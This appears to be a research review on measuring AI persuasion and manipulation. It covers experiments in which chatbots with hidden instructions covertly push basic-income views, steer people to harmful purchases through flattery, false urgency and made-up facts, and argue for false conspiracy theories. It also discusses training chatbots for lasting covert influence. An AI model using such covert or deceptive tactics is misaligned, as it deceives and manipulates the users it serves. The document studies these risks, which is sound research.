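Suppose a chatbot argues for a basic income once a month, and each conversation adds 10 points to whatever is left of the earlier effects. If the effects decline steadily, with 40% of the total remaining after each month, the total after each conversation goes 10, 14, 15.6, and never exceeds 10 / (1 − 0.4) = 16.7 points. If instead 4 of the 10 points are permanent and the other 6 fade within a month, the total goes 10, 14, 18, and reaches 46 after ten conversations. Real people would reach the end of the slider or get tired of the subject before then, but two patterns that look identical a month after one conversation can still lead to very different results after ten.

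If effects decline steadily, a system trying to win the woman's vote does best to save its arguments for the last few days before the election. If part of each effect is permanent, the system gains by starting early and persuading her a little at a time.

A rating of 55 alone doesn't show how much of the change will last, so the person's state θ would also have to record the lasting and temporary parts separately, or at least how long ago the change happened.

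Studies commonly measure attitudes only once, right after a single conversation, and few experiments have followed repeated conversations about the same subject. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a data set designed to address this. In it, people discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics with the same AI model over four weeks.

Repeated conversations with an AI don't always produce a lasting gain. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), people judged true and false information much better with a persuasive AI's help, but over four weeks they became less accurate at judging new items without it. The decline was about twice as steep for items they judged just after using the AI as for items they judged beforehand, possibly because they had come to depend on the AI or were tired.

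### Eight weeks of covert argument

The most direct test of whether small influences build up is the field experiment by Velez and colleagues. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice, image generation and other features of commercial products, and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People used it for four weeks before the experiment began, so that it would be familiar. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks:

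- 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of a basic income.
- 1,106 used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- 632 also used it without the instructions, but had one openly persuasive conversation about a basic income in the final survey.

The chatbot's secret instructions were to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs, taxes or automation, and then add one or two sentences for or against a basic income, at most once per conversation. Participants received $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

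The researchers chose a basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it and partly because it is easy to bring up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics about money to everyone's home screen, which raised the proportion to 60% by the end. The chatbot brought up a basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

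After eight weeks, the covert group had moved towards the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. That is about a tenth of the open conversation's effect of 0.36 standard deviations. The covert arguments shifted support for paying every adult $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

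Participants also answered one of the basic-income questions every week. None of the seven weekly comparisons before the final survey was significant, and the estimates did not clearly increase over time. If the influence was building up, it did so too slowly for this experiment to detect.

### The people the arguments reached

One obvious explanation for the small effect is that so many people never heard the argument. To allow for this, Velez and colleagues divided the effect by the increase in the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side:

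0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067.

Without rounding, the result is 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The divisor is 51 percentage points rather than 60 because some mentions of a basic income didn't support the assigned side. The calculation also assumes that the secret instructions influenced people only through these conversations. If the instructions also slanted answers about welfare or taxes that never mentioned a basic income, the calculation would overstate the effect on the people reached.

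People who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded. The researchers replayed participants' conversations from before the experiment to predict how often the chatbot would have a chance to argue its side with each person. The chatbot then argued its side an average of 1.87 times with the third of participants predicted to give it the most chances and 0.78 times with the third predicted to give it the fewest, but the covert instructions had no greater effect on the first group.

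Timing may have mattered more. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous seven days. This would fit with the effect of a passing remark fading within days. But what people chose to talk about affected which group they were in, so the difference could have another cause.

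Some participants noticed a difference. The covert group rated their chatbot 0.13 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 higher for bias than people who used the ordinary chatbot rated theirs. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages and trusted it about as much. The open persuader's ratings on the same two measures were 1.55 and 1.28 standard deviations higher than those for a neutral conversation.

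### One conversation and a whole policy

The two effects differ partly because they answer different questions. The persuasive effect in a survey experiment shows what a particular kind of conversation does once it takes place. A formal definition of manipulation concerns a policy π, the rule by which the system decides what to say in every situation. Its influence is a difference between two whole courses of states:

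E[θ_t under π] − E[θ_t under the default policy], for every time t from 1 to T.

A policy's influence depends on how often people give the system an opening to persuade them, whether the system uses it, how persuasive it is when it does, and how much of the effect remains at the next opening. It also depends on whether people start avoiding the subject or switch to another chatbot. An experimenter who pays people to discuss a basic income for ten minutes decides in advance how often openings occur and whether the system uses them, and cannot observe whether people would avoid the subject or leave. Velez and colleagues assigned people in the covert group to a policy and did not control the other factors.

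A rough calculation suggests that rarity and fading with a half-life of 23 days explain only part of the gap. People in the covert group had an average of 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The calculation assumes that these conversations were spread evenly over the eight weeks, that each was as persuasive as the open conversation, and that their effects added up and faded at that rate. The final effect would then have been about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly six times what the researchers found. The covert arguments must therefore have been much weaker, or their effects must have faded much faster. Weaker arguments are plausible, since the sentences that named a basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

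The effects of 0.034 and 0.36 are also hard to compare because the covert effect had days or weeks to fade, while the open conversation's effect was measured minutes afterwards. The researchers planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so it is unknown how much of either effect remained. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as the effects in *Levers*, it would have fallen to about 0.14 standard deviations by then.

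Neither type of experiment gives a developer enough to estimate V(θ), the reward a system can expect from a person in a given state. Survey experiments estimate the transition function T only for rare and unusually intense messages. The field experiment measures one policy's average result across everyone who used it and doesn't show how a different policy would do.

### Bolder and better-trained persuaders

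Velez and colleagues list reasons their estimate could be too high for ordinary use. They chose an issue on which people should be easy to persuade, paid participants to keep chatting, and added features that encouraged conversations about money. They expect a smaller effect on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election. They also note that people seldom raise politics with chatbots, citing Anthropic figures that elections and voting accounted for about 0.5% of US conversations with its Claude chatbot in the last week of September 2026.

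Other features of the experiment may make covert persuasion look weaker than it could be. The instructions were deliberately restrained, participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information, and they had used the service for only a month beforehand. A company could have its chatbot raise the subject more often, argue at greater length, or choose sources that favour one side. The test with social media shows that secret instructions can have a larger effect when people discuss the subject at length, although the researchers had paid those participants to discuss it.

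Velez and colleagues think that a company whose chatbot advocated more openly would be easier to catch and would lose users. To check whether open advocacy makes replies less appealing, they took 437 messages that the covert chatbot had answered by mentioning a basic income, and generated new replies using the openly persuasive instructions. A reward model, a program trained to predict which replies people prefer, scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the open ones. Companies that train chatbots on users' approval would therefore have some reason to avoid open advocacy, but less reason to avoid covert advocacy.

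No one had trained the chatbot in the field experiment to persuade, either. *Levers*, by contrast, used more than 56,000 conversations to train a reward model that predicts how far each possible reply will change a person's belief. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of the open-source models tested, and about 0.6 points to that of models already refined by leading companies.

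This method measures belief change only within a single conversation. A company that wanted lasting influence could instead train its chatbot on people's answers several weeks later, and the chatbot might learn which chances to persuade are worth taking and when to keep quiet. Collecting the data would be slow, and effects as small as those in the field experiment would be hard to learn from. But a company with hundreds of millions of users could run an experiment far larger than one with 3,160 people, and it could measure purchases or subscriptions without asking anyone what they believe.

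## Preferences and choices after a conversation

The fifth requirement, bearing on choice, is that a difference in the measured state must affect what the person does. For example, a campaign for a basic income gains nothing by moving the woman's score from 40 to 55 if she still refuses to sign its petition.

### Clicks and opinions

Designers of recommender systems start from choices because they have so many of them. Every list shown to a user produces a click or no click, and clicks also earn money. Researchers still have to infer the preferences behind the clicks, and the results depend on the rule they assume for how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues therefore also tested how badly their method performs when that rule is wrong.

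Conversations rarely involve choices like these. Someone chatting about a basic income isn't picking from a list, and the choice that matters most, a vote, may happen only once in several years and in secret. Opinion questions take a few seconds, and almost everyone answers them. Most persuasion researchers have therefore measured opinions, which doesn't show whether people also act differently.

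### Four ways to get a signature

Suppose a chatbot asks the woman to sign the petition, and she decides by expected utility, which means that she multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Her only uncertainty is whether employment would fall. A basic income is worth 12 to her if employment holds up and −8 if it falls, and refusing to sign is worth 0. To keep the sums simple, she treats her signature as if it settled the matter. If p is her credence that employment would fall, then

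value of signing = 12(1 − p) − 8p.

At her original credence of 0.7, signing is worth 3.6 − 5.6 = −2, so she refuses. The chatbot could get her to sign in several ways.

| What the chatbot changes | How | Value of signing | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | −2 | 0 |
| Her belief | Her credence that employment would fall drops to 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Her preferences | She cares more about poverty, so success is worth 22 | 1 | 0 |
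| Her attention | A sad story keeps employment out of her mind | 12 | 0 |
| The pressure on her | Saying no to a friendly chatbot costs her 3 in embarrassment | −2 | −3 |

She signs in every case but the first. Under pressure, she signs for a policy she still expects to do more harm than good.

Asking for her credence about employment would detect only the change of belief. Her agreement rating would probably rise whether her belief or her preferences had changed, because the policy would look better to her either way, so the rating wouldn't show which had changed. Asking about employment could also remind her of the subject and so hide the lapse of attention. The pressure might not affect any of her answers.

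Beliefs can also change without affecting her choice. Signing becomes worthwhile only when p falls below 12/20, or 0.6. A chatbot could lower her credence from 0.95 to 0.65 without getting her to sign, whereas a drop from 0.61 to 0.59 would be enough. Researchers can therefore infer little about the number of signatures from an average belief shift unless they also know how many people were close to the threshold.

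### Agents with a hidden incentive

Asking people to rate several options gets closer to choice than asking them to rate one opinion. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with 233 people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Each participant was given three hypothetical scenarios, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every scenario described what an imaginary user needed and offered four options, one good and three harmful. In the purchase scenarios, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one over the user's budget, and one with a low initial price but high subscription fees.

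Participants rated all four options on a ten-point scale, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, came in three versions:

- The neutral agent tried to help the user.
- The manipulative agent had secret instructions that awarded it 100 points for steering the participant to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good one.
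- The strategy-equipped agent had the same instructions and a list of 11 manipulative tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

| | Neutral | Manipulative | Strategy-equipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved towards the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: average rating of the hidden target | 5.53 to 5.74 | 5.54 to 7.04 | 5.89 to 7.55 |
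| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved towards the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The list of tactics made no significant difference to how often people switched. A "switch" means that the participant's highest-rated option changed, not that they bought anything. Harmful switches include moves from one harmful option to another.

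These ratings rank the options, so they measure something close to a preference. But participants were judging what would suit an imaginary user, whose needs and budget were on the screen. A fitness tracker that costs more than the user can spend is a poor choice for that user, even if the participant would like to own it. People who switched to it probably believed something false, overlooked something, or went along with the agent. The emotional scenarios are less clear, because the good option reflects the researchers' judgement about healthy ways of coping.

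The ratings can't show which of these explanations is right. In the purchase conversations, the strategy-equipped agent diverted attention from a drawback in 23.1% of its replies, made up information in 3.9% and created false urgency in 3.0%. All three tactics can raise the same rating, though the first shifts attention, the second changes beliefs and the third applies pressure.

### Books and savings plans

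Measuring what people actually choose can detect influence that their ratings of those choices would miss. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue, a fifth of which software had secretly marked as sponsored. Among people who used a search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about the rate expected by chance. Among those who used a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% did.

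Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for $1. Most people in every group took the dollar, and the share who kept the book, between 30.3% and 38.7%, did not differ significantly between groups. Chatbot users were no more confident than search page users that their book suited them. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot created real conviction, because people would otherwise have given up their books more readily. Another possibility is that many readers would have been equally happy with any of several books, so their choice was easy to change.

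After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it, but some evidently objected to how they came to choose it.

Book choices can't show who made a mistake, because tastes differ. The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg that avoids this problem. They asked 3,700 people to choose between two savings plans that followed the same fictional stock index and differed only in two fees. Each plan was cheaper on one fee, but for any amount a participant chose to save, one plan was cheaper overall. Participants earned more money for better decisions.

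Without advice, about 64% of people chose the cheaper plan. This rose to 87% when a chatbot recommended that plan and fell to 34% when it recommended the more expensive one. Nobody has a good reason to pay more for the same investment, so choosing the more expensive plan is a mistake, not a matter of taste. It isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning, though, since trusting an adviser can be sensible when advisers are usually right.

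### Petitions and attitudes

If attitudes drove action, the conversations that changed attitudes most should also have the largest effects on what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, which reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. They assigned each person one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform and the welfare of pigs. In a conversation of about seven minutes, an AI model tried to persuade the person to sign, without revealing this aim. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form.

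The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The control group talked about an unrelated subject, such as recycling, so part of the effect may come from hearing about the petition before being asked to sign it.

A conversation's effect on attitudes did not reliably predict its effect on action. Across 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, but both are imprecise because they are based on so few points. The second is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

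Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. Letting the AI combine all the strategies had the largest effect, at 23.7 points. All eight strategies produced many more signatures, including some that had no significant effect on attitudes. A researcher who measured only attitudes would have missed the effect of those strategies.

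Hackenburg and colleagues found a likely reason when they separated people by their initial views. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, whereas signing increased mainly among people who did. A supporter who rates a petition at 6 out of 7 has little left to learn about its merits but may not have signed it yet. An opponent can move from 2 to 4 and still not want to sign. Political scientists call getting supporters to act mobilisation, and changing people's views persuasion.

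Attitudes can still affect action. The correlations compare types of conversation, not individuals, and prior support clearly affected who signed. But a chatbot may get a supporter to sign without changing her attitude, which is what most experiments measure.

### Donations from small sums

In their comparison of AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Claude had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, one of the strategies from the petition experiments.

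The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Compared with the canvassers, the AI increased the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points and the average gift among donors by about 13 pence.

These donations are real, but they come from money that people received only for taking part in the study. People may also give away a sum as small as 21 pence to please a friendly conversation partner, so politeness can distort actions as well as survey answers. Getting someone to give £20 a month from their salary would be a much harder test. The petition experiments also measured actions that took little effort, and Akbulut and colleagues used small bonuses when they tested whether people would back their answers with money.

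An AI's advice can also seem convincing without changing how much people pledge to charity. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI's advice far more convincing than the human advice, by 0.91 standard deviations. Yet average pledges did not differ significantly between the groups, at £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without any advice.

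The AI had no instructions to raise donations. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90, and it endorsed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations. The experiment is therefore little evidence of what a determined fundraiser could achieve. It does show that ratings of how convincing people found a conversation can't replace a measure of what they did afterwards. The results also don't rule out a sizeable effect, since people advised by the AI could plausibly have given anywhere from £10 less to £1 more than people who got no advice.

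### Candidates and votes

Researchers can count signatures and donations, but they can't see how a participant votes in a secret ballot. They can ask which candidate the participant prefers, which is at least a choice between options. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues did this in experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025. Brief chats with an AI moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

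A shift in preference may not change a vote. Someone who moves from strongly preferring one candidate to slightly preferring the same one will still vote for that candidate. Asking how people would vote if the election were today shows who has switched candidates, but their answers don't commit them to anything, and they may change their minds or stay at home. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), it is unclear whether the effects would occur in real political settings.

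### Choice as the state

Belief ratings can miss changes in behaviour, so designers might instead define the state as the probability that a person picks each available option. Choices are observable, and a system's reward comes from them, so designers of a petition chatbot could estimate V(θ), the expected reward from a person, by counting signatures. Companies also have far more data on what people click and buy than on what they believe.

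But the same choice can come from different states. Suppose four women sign the petition, one for each of the reasons in the earlier table. A week later, each gets a similar petition by email, with no chatbot waiting for her answer. The woman who signed out of embarrassment now refuses, and the woman whose belief changed signs again. If the second woman then learns that the chatbot invented its evidence about employment, her credence returns to 0.7 and she refuses the next petition. The woman who has come to care more about poverty still signs. A state that included only the first signature would give the same prediction for all four women, so it would fail the sufficiency requirement.

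Collecting more choices doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A standard model of choice allows for some randomness:

probability of signing = 1 / (1 + e^(−kU)).

Here U is the value of signing minus the value of refusing, and k measures how consistently the person acts on that difference. Only their product can be inferred from the choices. If U is −2 and k is 0.42, the woman signs about 30% of such petitions. If a chatbot rushes her, so that she chooses more carelessly and k falls to 0.1, she signs 45% of them, although her beliefs and preferences are unchanged. An analyst who assumed that k was still 0.42 would infer that U had risen to about −0.5 and that she had come to like the policy more.

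A definition based on bounded rationality has to distinguish these cases. An ideal reasoner who learned that employment was less likely to fall might also sign, so researchers can't tell from the signature alone whether θ₁ differs from θ_ideal. To work out what an ideal reasoner would have done, they need to know what the woman believed and wanted, and her circumstances when she decided.

Experiments can separate some of these. Researchers could ask about beliefs as well as recording the choice, then correct any false claims and see whether people change their minds. They could also let people confirm their decision a day later, away from the chatbot and under less pressure. In the savings experiment, the researchers could identify mistakes because they knew that participants wanted the cheaper plan. They can't identify mistakes about a basic income in the same way, because the conversation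 may change how much the woman cares about poverty or employment.

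## Telling manipulation from persuasion when beliefs change equally

The sixth requirement is a standard of comparison for where a person's belief should have ended up. Without one, equal belief shifts look the same whatever caused them.

Standards are easier to compare on a claim that is either true or false. Suppose it is true that most basic-income trials found no fall in employment. The woman rates how likely this claim is to be true, from 0 to 100, and she starts at 40 in each of these five conversations.

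| Conversation | What the chatbot does | Her rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| True statistic | It accurately reports the results of a large trial. | 55 |
| Invented statistic | It reports the results of a trial that never took place. | 55 |
| Fear | It gives no evidence, but describes her losing her job and her home until she badly wants to believe that the policy works. | 55 |
| Kept from learning | She mentions a review of the trials that would have taken her to 55. The chatbot, which opposes a basic income, tells her not to bother reading it. | 40 |
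| Altered choice | It makes her feel guilty until she agrees to a monthly donation that she can't afford. | 40 |

Most people would call the first conversation honest persuasion and the second deception. The third is harder to classify. One tactic of manipulators listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is creating an emotional state that makes a choice "seem more appropriate than it really is". But Carroll and colleagues doubt that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking are clearly manipulative, even though the pictures tell smokers nothing new. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Berger, 2026) quotes a definition of deception by Dung that would cover the fourth conversation, because it includes causing someone to miss a true belief as well as causing a false one.

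A shift score is the same for the first three conversations, which changed her rating, although one was honest and one was a lie. It is zero for the last two, which left her rating unchanged.

A control group helps with the fourth conversation only if its members read the review. They would then average 55, and the chatbot's effect would be 40 − 55 = −15 points. A control group that talked about autumn would stay at 40, and the effect would be zero.

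### Conspiracy theories argued both ways

Equal shifts in belief with very different causes also occur in real experiments. In an experiment reported in the July 2026 version of their paper, Costello and colleagues had an AI argue to each participant either for or against a conspiracy theory the participant was unsure about. Automated fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so when the AI argued for a theory, it was nearly always arguing for something false.

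In the first of the four experiments, with 1,092 people, belief rose by 13.6 points among those who heard the case for their theory and fell by 12.1 points among those who heard the case against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size, so no one could have told from size alone which group the AI had misled.

The experiments had no control group, because earlier studies had found almost no change in people who talked about something else. Random assignment makes the 25.7-point gap between the two groups credible, but it doesn't show how much of the gap came from the AI raising belief in one group and how much from lowering it in the other. If belief would have fallen by 2 points anyway, the AI raised it by 15.6 points in the first group and lowered it by only 10.1 in the second.

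Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that arguments for a theory persuaded many people that there might be some truth in it, while arguments against it led a smaller number to abandon it. But a large shift is not a sign of honest persuasion, since some of the people who were misled moved just as far.

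Participants' opinions of the AI were a poor guide. Those who heard the case for their theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger than those who heard the case against it did (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84), and found it less adversarial. Their trust in AI also rose more, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37. All participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so an AI that argued against one was also challenging their judgement.

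Corrections did more to separate the groups. After people had heard the case for a theory, the researchers told them that the AI might have used false information, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the fourth experiment, both groups had a corrective conversation, which reversed the effect of arguing for a theory but left the effect of arguing against one in place. However, the correcting chatbot was also trying to persuade people, and learning about the deception may have made them distrust everything they had heard.

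In the third experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when told to argue against a theory, but it raised belief by only 4.6 points when told to argue for one, compared with 11.9 in the second experiment, which had no such instruction. In 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to support the theory, it did not, and it often argued against the theory instead. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as before. The researchers had not preregistered this experiment and describe its results as exploratory.

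The instruction reduced the proportion of false claims in favour of the theories from 22.8% to 5.9%, but true claims can also mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells you about real recent crashes because they don't want you to board a plane. In the first experiment, belief rose by 10.7 points even in the quarter of pro-theory conversations with the most accurate claims. A fact-checker could therefore approve every sentence and still miss that the conversation as a whole was misleading.

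In the fourth experiment, with 1,272 people and four newer models, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Among those who heard the case against their theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 argued for a theory, each raised belief by more than 20 points, but the share who would post in its favour rose by less than 9 percentage points with each model, and neither rise in posting was quite statistically significant. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them.

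Arguments against a theory had the larger effect on sharing even among people whose beliefs had not moved towards the AI's side. As in the fifth conversation, people's willingness to act can apparently change without a change in belief. But here the change may not have involved manipulation, since someone who still half believes a theory may just be more careful about repeating it in public.

### Manipulative cues and their results

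The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues measured a chatbot's methods separately from their results. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Gemini 3 Pro promoted one side of a public policy, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. One version was told to use manipulative cues. Another had the same hidden aim without that instruction, and was told not to deceive anyone. The comparison group turned over cards with one-sided arguments.

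For people who started on the opposite side from the chatbot, the researchers recorded whether their rating crossed 50. For everyone else, they recorded whether it moved further in the chatbot's direction. Under this rule, moving someone from 40 to 55 counts as a success, but moving someone from 5 to 45 does not. Participants then had two chances to act on their final view.

| Subject | Commitment | Money |
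|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Sign a petition | Donate some of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | Ask to talk to a financial adviser | Stake some of a bonus on the chosen investment |
| Health | Ask to talk to a health adviser | Give up some of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned only at the end.

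Another AI model checked the chatbot's replies about public policy for eight cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and pressure to conform. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was not. Both versions outperformed the cards at changing beliefs and collecting signatures, but they did not differ significantly from each other. If the cues were what changed people's minds, the version told to use them should have done clearly better.

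The results varied by subject. The instructions to manipulate helped the chatbot strengthen people's views about investments and change which supplement they preferred. Without those instructions, it was worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference for a supplement. In finance, both versions got more people to stake their bonus than the cards did, but neither significantly affected what people did about their health.

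The results for individual cues were also inconsistent. In the policy conversations, people moved less towards the chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned other groups. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. A chatbot may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, which would make the appeal look ineffective even if it worked.

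Ordinary persuasion may also have contributed to these results, which is why the researchers use the term "persuasive efficacy". Even when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate, about 70% of its replies contained none of the eight cues, and a change in someone's rating doesn't show which replies caused it.

In the advice conversations that Shen and colleagues studied, the only language measure related to how much beliefs changed was a general rating of persuasiveness, not a count of manipulative tactics. Language models that read the transcripts predicted the changes moderately well, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46.

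### Four possible standards

Neither the size of a shift nor the number of cues is enough to identify manipulation, so a definition needs a standard to compare the result with. Researchers could ask whether the woman's new belief is accurate, whether she would endorse it if she were well informed and thought it over, whether she wanted to be changed in this way, or what methods the chatbot used.

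Suppose that after studying all the public evidence, she would rate the claim at 80 and turn down the donation. Suppose also that she wants chatbots to influence her only with honest evidence. This table shows which conversations each standard would count against the chatbot.

| Conversation | Accuracy | Endorsement | Her preferences about being changed | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statistic | No | No | No | No |
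| Invented statistic | No | No | Yes | If coders check the facts |
| Fear | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kept from learning | If compared with what she would have learned | If compared with what she would have learned | Yes | If coders know about the review |
| Altered choice | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing her with the person she would have been without the chatbot, as the "safe shifts" for recommender systems do, would not separate the first three conversations either. Both the true statistic and the lie would count as departures.

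### Accuracy of the belief

The simplest standard is that a chatbot should not leave people further from the truth. In the first three conversations, the woman's credence in a true claim rises from 0.40 to 0.55, so her Brier penalty falls from 0.36 to about 0.20. The lie improves her accuracy as much as the real statistic does, so both meet the standard. An honest chatbot can fail it, for example by accurately reporting a trial that happened to have an unusual result.

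A system designed to give people well-founded beliefs might have to deceive them. Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024) gives the example of an AI that hides evidence of vaccine side effects so that people will hold the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. The truth of the resulting beliefs may not be enough to classify the bad cases either. Cohen's *Manipulation and Deception* (2020) argues that some manipulation causes false beliefs without being deception, so false belief can't distinguish the two. It also notes that emotional manipulation can be quite open.

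Accuracy is a more useful test over many conversations than in one. Honest evidence will sometimes mislead people by chance, but a chatbot that regularly leaves them less accurate on questions with known answers is doing harm, whatever its methods. This test separates the two groups in the conspiracy experiments, which the size of the shifts could not do. It cannot be applied to the woman's original rating of 40 for a basic income, because that rating was neither true nor false.

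### Endorsement on informed reflection

Tarsney instead compares a person's beliefs and choices with those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has been shown all the relevant public information and has had enough time to think. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move her beliefs on that question further from the ones she would endorse under those conditions, and manipulative if it tends to move her choices further from them. A chatbot that talked her into the donation would therefore count as manipulative even if it changed none of her beliefs.

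Suppose a statement moves a woman's belief from 40 to 55. If her considered view is 80, the shift brings her closer to it. If her considered view is 45, the shift takes her from 5 points away to 10 points away, which makes the statement deceptive even though it pushed her in the right direction.

The conditions are only semi-ideal because Tarsney doesn't assume that the person in them will reason well. Researchers can put a real person in something close to these conditions and ask what she thinks, which they can't do with a perfect Bayesian. Asking her also keeps developers from deciding what a rational person would believe. But if she studied all the evidence and still believed a conspiracy theory, that belief would be the standard for her, and a chatbot that talked her out of it would count as deceiving her.

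Tarsney's standard also doesn't depend on how people reach a belief, so both the invented statistic and the appeal to fear pass it. He defends this by pointing out that a rule against bypassing people's reasoning would condemn an AI so trustworthy that people believe whatever it tells them. His definition can still classify the invented statistic as deceptive if it is applied to a different question, because the statistic improves the woman's view of trials in general but deceives her about whether that particular trial took place. Similarly, the appeal to fear is deceptive about her chances of losing her job if it exaggerates them. If it doesn't, it looks much more like the warning pictures on cigarette packets.

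Berger objects that definitions like Tarsney's also cover simpler, less dangerous forms of deception. He would call deception strategic only if the system has internal states that work like a belief that the claim is false and a desire for the person to accept it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that intention-based criteria are difficult to apply to AI systems because most people think these systems have no intentions. Tarsney avoids this problem by focusing on an AI's effects, which can be dangerous whatever is going on inside it. Berger's distinction could help developers identify the most dangerous systems, but they couldn't use it to determine what the woman should have believed.

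A more practical problem is the time Tarsney's test takes. It requires each person's initial belief, their belief after talking to the AI, and the belief they would endorse after proper research. He estimates that testing a single model would take thousands of hours, and companies produce many versions of each model.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes the third measurement from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answer questions, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question competing experts and then answer again. The study used poll results for 65 proposals, including monthly cash grants of $1,000 for every adult. It recruited 4,088 Americans. Most discussed some of these proposals with one of six AI models, and the rest talked to a model about travel.

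Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. This relationship was significant for political proposals (p = 0.02) and proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01), and there was no sign of it in the travel group. However, the AI conversations increased the spread of opinions by about 0.1 points on a 0–10 scale, whereas deliberation had reduced it by 0.13. The increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed in the polls but not after the AI conversations, perhaps because chatbots are more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear.

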